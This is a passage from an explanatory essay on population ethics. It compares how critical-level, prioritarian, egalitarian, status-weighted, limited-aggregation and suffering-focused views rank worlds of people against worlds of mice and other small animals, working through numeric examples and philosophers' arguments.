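A level of 5 excludes mice, but it doesn't necessarily exclude every animal that uses fewer resources than a person. Suppose a dog has a lifetime welfare of 10 and needs a twentieth of a person's resources. Twenty dogs would add 100, while one person using the same resources would add 75, so the population engineer would replace people with dogs. She could prevent this by raising the level to 10 or more, but then many human lives that are worth living might fall below it.

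Critical levels also lead to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Adding a million happy mice lowers the total by 4.5 million, while adding fifty thousand people in torment, at −80 each, lowers it by only 4.25 million. On this view, it would be better to add the tormented people than the happy mice.

Judging a mouse by a standard meant for people may seem unfair, so each species could have its own critical level. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson assumed that the human level is higher, because people can care about their past and future as parts of one life. In *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, Williamson (2021) argues that universal and species-relative levels both lead to serious problems, and that setting a level for each individual doesn't work either.

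Suppose the level is 5 for people and 0.1 for mice. Each mouse at 0.5 then adds 0.4, so 1,900 of them outweigh the ten people. The view can also favour one small animal over an entire society. If 8 billion people had 4.9 units each, just below the human level, they would make the world worse by 800 million units, whereas one such mouse would make it slightly better. In Williamson's own example, "a single mayfly is better than a large human civilisation" whose members all have good lives that don't quite reach the human level.

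Cato and Ishida prove that adjusting the levels can't solve the problem, as long as neither level is negative and the two differ. If the level for mice is zero, enough barely happy mice are better than any number of very happy people. If it is above zero, some mice with lives worth living will fall below it, and one person in torment will be better than a large enough number of those mice. For example, if the level is 0 for people and 5 for mice, a person at −80 lowers the total by 80, while 18 mice at 0.5 lower it by 81.

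Cato and Ishida tentatively prefer a lower level for people than for animals, and accept the implication about the tormented person. They doubt that greater mental capacities justify a higher level for people. If greater capacities did justify one, a human-like species with weaker minds would have a lower level than ours, so one of its members could improve the world while one of us with the same welfare made it worse.

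Cato and Ishida also consider a rule that compares populations by their people first and by their animals only to break ties. This avoids both bad results, but they grant that it may be speciesist. They suggest it might be acceptable for insects but not for whales. It is hard to accept for mice too, because the slightest improvement for one person would outweigh a trillion mice in agony.

### Priority to the worse off

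Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more if the individual who gets it is badly off. We can represent this by converting each individual's welfare into a score that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases, and then adding up the scores. A simple example is the square root of each individual's welfare, at least for lives that aren't worse than nothing. This differs from the square-root rule for species, which reduced the value of extra members.

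One person with a welfare of 100 has more than 100 mice with 0.9 each, who have 90 in total. But the mice come out ahead if we give priority to the worse off by adding the square roots of each individual's welfare. The square root of 100 is 10, and the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95, so the total is 10 for the person and about 95 for the mice.

Giving priority to the worse off makes the repugnant conclusion harder to avoid, because it gives the most weight to the first units of welfare in each life, and a hundred small lives contain more of those units than one large life. If welfare is simply added up, it takes 101 lives at 1 to outweigh one life at 100. If the square roots of each life's welfare are added instead, it takes only 11. Priority therefore makes the problem worse for someone who adopts it because totalism would replace people with mice.

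Combining priority with a critical level can reverse the result. If we subtract the square root of 5 from each individual's score, every mouse in the example makes the world worse. But Cato and Ishida's proof covers priority weights too, so this view must still either rank enough barely happy animals above any number of people, or rank a tormented person above a crowd of happy animals.

Priority is more attractive as a guide to helping individuals who already exist. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) compare spending $10 on a malaria net for a person with spending it on expensive cheese for a mouse. The mouse is worse off, but the person may have far more to gain. Suppose the net raises the person's welfare from 40 to 60, and the cheese raises the mouse's from 0.5 to 0.6. The person's score rises by 1.4 and the mouse's by less than 0.07,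 so we should buy the net.

The result would change if the same $10 bought enough cheese to benefit 30 mice equally. Their scores would rise by a total of about 2.0, more than the person's 1.4, although their total welfare would rise by only 3 units and the person's by 20. So even for existing individuals, priority favours people only when small animals are difficult or expensive to help.

### Equality with mice

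Egalitarians object to some individuals being much worse off than others. Most animals are worse off than most people, so if equality applies to everyone who has welfare, we should transfer a great deal from people to animals. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne explored this implication in *Of Mice and Men* (2005) and called it the "Problematic Conclusion". *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, summarises the difficulty.

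The world with ten people and a million mice shows how extreme it is. If welfare could pass from one individual to another without loss, perfect equality would leave everyone with about 0.5008 units. Each person would lose 79.5 units and each mouse would gain 0.0008.

Equality also gives us no reason to prefer people to mice. A world of mice who all have 0.5 is just as equal as a world of people who all have 80. If both groups exist, removing either would end the inequality between them. Most egalitarians also care about total welfare, but removing the ten people would reduce the total by only 0.16%.

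To avoid the Problematic Conclusion, Vallentyne proposed equalising fortune, which is welfare relative to an individual's cognitive capacities. Suppose a mouse has 0.5 units of welfare out of a possible 0.6, while a person has 50 out of a possible 100. The mouse has much less welfare than the person but is doing well for a mouse, so on this view the person may have the stronger claim to help.

*Practical Ethics* objects that the same reasoning would weaken the claims of people with severe cognitive disabilities, who might have little welfare but also limited capacities. It would also treat two ordinary adults unequally if one was more intelligent. We could instead count everyone above some level of capacity equally, which Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, describes as Rawls's approach. But Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that any such line is arbitrary,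 because a tiny difference in mental capacity would make an enormous moral difference.

The post therefore accepts that we should give up a great deal for animals. A commenter replied that equality is a matter of justice within a society and applies only to those who can take part in social cooperation. The author answered that our society imposes burdens on many animals even though they can't take part. That is a good reason to include farm animals, but a wild mouse that never meets a human bears few of those burdens. Limiting equality to members of a society could therefore avoid the most extreme transfers without ranking anyone by intelligence.

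### Does a person have a higher moral status?

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan rejects unitarianism, the view that people and animals have the same moral status and that equal amounts of welfare therefore matter equally, whoever has them. If a few people lived as well as we do and vast numbers of others had as little welfare as mice, we would find this inequality appalling. Unitarians seem to have to find the actual gap between people and mice just as appalling, and to conclude that we should do more for mice. Kagan finds this "impossible to take seriously".

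He considers four distributive principles: equality, priority for the worse off, bringing everyone up to an adequate level, and giving individuals what they deserve. He thinks all four face the same difficulty. His solution is to let moral status vary with psychological capacities. A mouse still has some claim to a fair share, but an adequate life for a mouse contains much less welfare than an adequate life for a person, so the welfare gap between them is no longer a serious injustice.

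Kagan also counts capacities that an individual could have had. A person born with severe brain damage could have developed ordinary abilities, so on his view they have a higher status than an animal whose actual abilities are similar to theirs. This answers the objection about disability, but it requires believing that what someone might have been affects how much they matter now.

Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that unitarians needn't redirect most of their resources to mice. People have more to gain than mice and may also be able to suffer more, partly because they can remember and dread pain, so the worst-off human may be worse off than any mouse. We also know little about how to help mice. Leaving them a plate of cheese might disturb their habitat, and making their lives safer could harm other animals.

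Brouwer and van der Deijl also accuse Kagan of counting the same capacities twice. A person's mental abilities already give them more welfare to gain or lose, and Kagan uses those abilities again to give each unit of that welfare more weight. Suppose a villain forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a person and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately. It is hard to see why the person's ability to appreciate fine art should make their pain matter more. Kagan, however, would be inclined to help the person if both had the same amount of welfare at stake.

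Crummett challenges the intuition behind Kagan's argument with a case from fantasy novels. Elves live for centuries but have minds much like ours, so Kagan should give them and us roughly the same status. Equality, priority and desert would then all imply that elves should make large sacrifices for humans, which few readers believe. An elf philosopher could copy Kagan's reasoning and conclude that, since elves obviously don't owe us so much, humans must have a lower status.

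Crummett thinks the explanation is that we object less to inequality when nature causes it. The gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans is objectionable because racism causes it, but hardly anyone is outraged that people with good genes outlive people with bad ones. If we are right to make this distinction, the natural gap between people and mice is acceptable even if they have equal status. If we are wrong, we should also distrust Kagan's feeling that the gap is acceptable. Either way, the argument for degrees of status loses most of its force.

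The same problem arises with real animals. Suppose mice and Greenland sharks have similar mental capacities. Mice live for only a year or two, but it would be odd for a zookeeper to improve their enclosure instead of the sharks' just to compensate for their short lives, if the sharks would benefit much more. Kagan could reply that both species have adequate lives, but Crummett doubts that we can judge this independently of how long a species usually lives. We think 80 years is a decent life for a person, yet we would be horrified if poor elves died at 80.

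Even if Kagan is right, degrees of status would protect people from replacement only if the differences were large enough. When we gave priority to the worse off, the 100 mice scored 95 in total and the person scored 10, so each mouse's score would have to count for less than about a tenth as much as a person's to reverse the result. On O'Brien's figures, the 600 mice that could live on one person's food have 150 times as much welfare as the person, so a unit of their welfare would have to count for less than 1/150 as much as a unit of ours. Kagan doesn't give precise weights, and suggests using perhaps four to six levels of status in practice.

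### When small claims don't add up

Many people would save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. They can still think that numbers matter in other cases. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested that preventing enough cases of permanent paralysis could be more important than saving one life, because paralysis, unlike a headache, is serious enough to be relevant when a life is at stake. Alex Voorhoeve developed a similar view in 2014 and gave extra weight to the claims of people who would otherwise be worse off. Philosophers call such views limited aggregation, because they let us add up claims only if each one is large enough compared with the largest claim on the other side.

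Limited aggregation seems to explain why we shouldn't let a person die to help any number of insects, though Lohmar (2025) sets out and rejects this argument in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*. The argument is that if an insect's whole life contains less than a thousandth of the welfare in a human life, saving it may be as irrelevant as curing a headache when a person's life is at stake.

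Lohmar asks us to imagine a creature that could gain a million times as much welfare as any human. Our largest benefits would be tiny compared with the creature's, so by the same reasoning we should save it rather than any number of people. He thinks this is clearly wrong. A billion people would together gain a thousand times as much as the creature. We could say that human benefits are large enough to count however much another being would gain, but the creature would presumably set the threshold above our benefits, just as we set it above those of insects.

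He adds that never helping insects would be unfair, since a bee's life is all the bee has, even if it may seem insignificant to us. Someone with money to give can almost always use it to save human lives, so the view would forbid spending any of it on insects, however much good it would do. Even taking a minute to let a trapped bee out of a room might be wrong, since many saved minutes could eventually help a person.

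Lohmar proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough in absolute terms or large enough relative to the most its recipient could ever have. A headache cure is small in both ways compared with a human life, so it is irrelevant. But saving a bee gives the bee almost everything it could have, so saving enough bees could be better than saving a person, though he doesn't say how many it would take. He also wants enough headaches to outweigh one bee's life, since letting everyone on Earth have a headache to save a bee would be absurd. The proposal fits our judgements about these cases better than the simpler rule, but it doesn't protect people absolutely.

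All these arguments concern individuals who already exist and need help. A drowning person has a claim on us that we can compare with the claims of mice or bees. But when we choose between a future of people and a future of mice, none of those individuals exist yet, and the ones we don't create will have no complaint. Under limited aggregation, it may therefore be wrong to let people die for the sake of mice but permissible to bring about a world in which mice gradually replace us.

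The boundary between the two kinds of choice isn't always clear. Lohmar points out that improving conditions for small animals on a large scale would probably change which animals are born, so we would be replacing worse-off animals with better-off ones instead of helping particular animals. He warns against making too much of this, because climate policies also affect which people are born, and we still think those policies matter. Limited aggregation would rule out the world of mice only if we applied it to possible lives as well as existing ones, and it would then become a form of lexical superiority, with the same problems.

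### Giving priority to suffering

Some people think that preventing suffering is more important than creating happiness. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that pleasure can't outweigh pain and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering. Taken literally, this is negative utilitarianism, which seems to require destroying all sentient life, as R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958. A negative utilitarian wouldn't replace people with mice, but would replace them with trees or bacteria, assuming these feel nothing.

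We can help those who suffer most without holding such an extreme view. A doctor who treats a patient in agony before one with a sore throat doesn't have to think the hospital would be better empty. But if we give suffering extra weight when deciding which lives should exist, even a moderate weight can count against people existing.

Suppose each person's welfare of 80 consists of 100 units of happiness minus 20 of suffering, and each mouse's welfare of 0.5 consists of 0.6 units of happiness minus 0.1 of suffering. If suffering counts five and a half times as much as happiness, a person's life scores −10 and a mouse's scores +0.05. Adding mice would then be good and adding people would be bad, even though each person has far more happiness than suffering. If suffering counts more than six times as much, an empty world is better than a world of people or a world of mice.

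Mogensen shows that we can reach a similar conclusion without assuming that suffering has extra weight. His argument relies on two claims that many people find plausible. One is that however many good lives there are, enough lives that are slightly worse than nothing can outweigh them. The other is that some number of lives in extreme agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of such slightly bad lives.

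The first claim implies that some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh any population of wonderful lives. The second implies that ten billion lives in agony would be worse than those slightly bad lives, so the lives in agony would outweigh the wonderful lives too. The same is true of one life in agony if we can always compare two populations and unaffected lives make no difference to the ranking. If one life in agony were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives, ten billion lives in agony would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad lives, which contradicts the second claim. So adding a single life in extreme agony makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives we add with it.

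Some people find this conclusion plausible in itself because of Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Mogensen thinks we object mainly to how the citizens use the child. He imagines a version in which the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her to suffer.

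The argument appears to support the view that an empty world would be better, because some future life will almost certainly be terrible. Mogensen mentions two ways to soften this conclusion. We could reserve the term "extreme agony" for suffering so terrible that perhaps nobody will endure a life of it. And even if extinction would be the better outcome, we might have strong reasons to preserve humanity, since a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what we should do.

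Denying that all populations are comparable doesn't help much, because it would only raise the number of lives in agony needed to outweigh all the good lives from one to ten billion. By one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, so ten billion would be only one in a billion billion of them.

We could reject the second claim and accept, as totalists already do, that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. The alternative is to reject the first claim and hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them, which means that some goods outrank others.

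Which claim we reject affects how we judge the world as it is. Mogensen suggests that even if most small animals have bad lives, those lives may be only slightly bad, because so many of the animals die within days and are perhaps barely conscious. If enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, the fish that die young could by themselves make the world worse than an empty one. If they can't, someone could agree that most of these fish would be better off never hatching and still think the best human lives make the world good overall.
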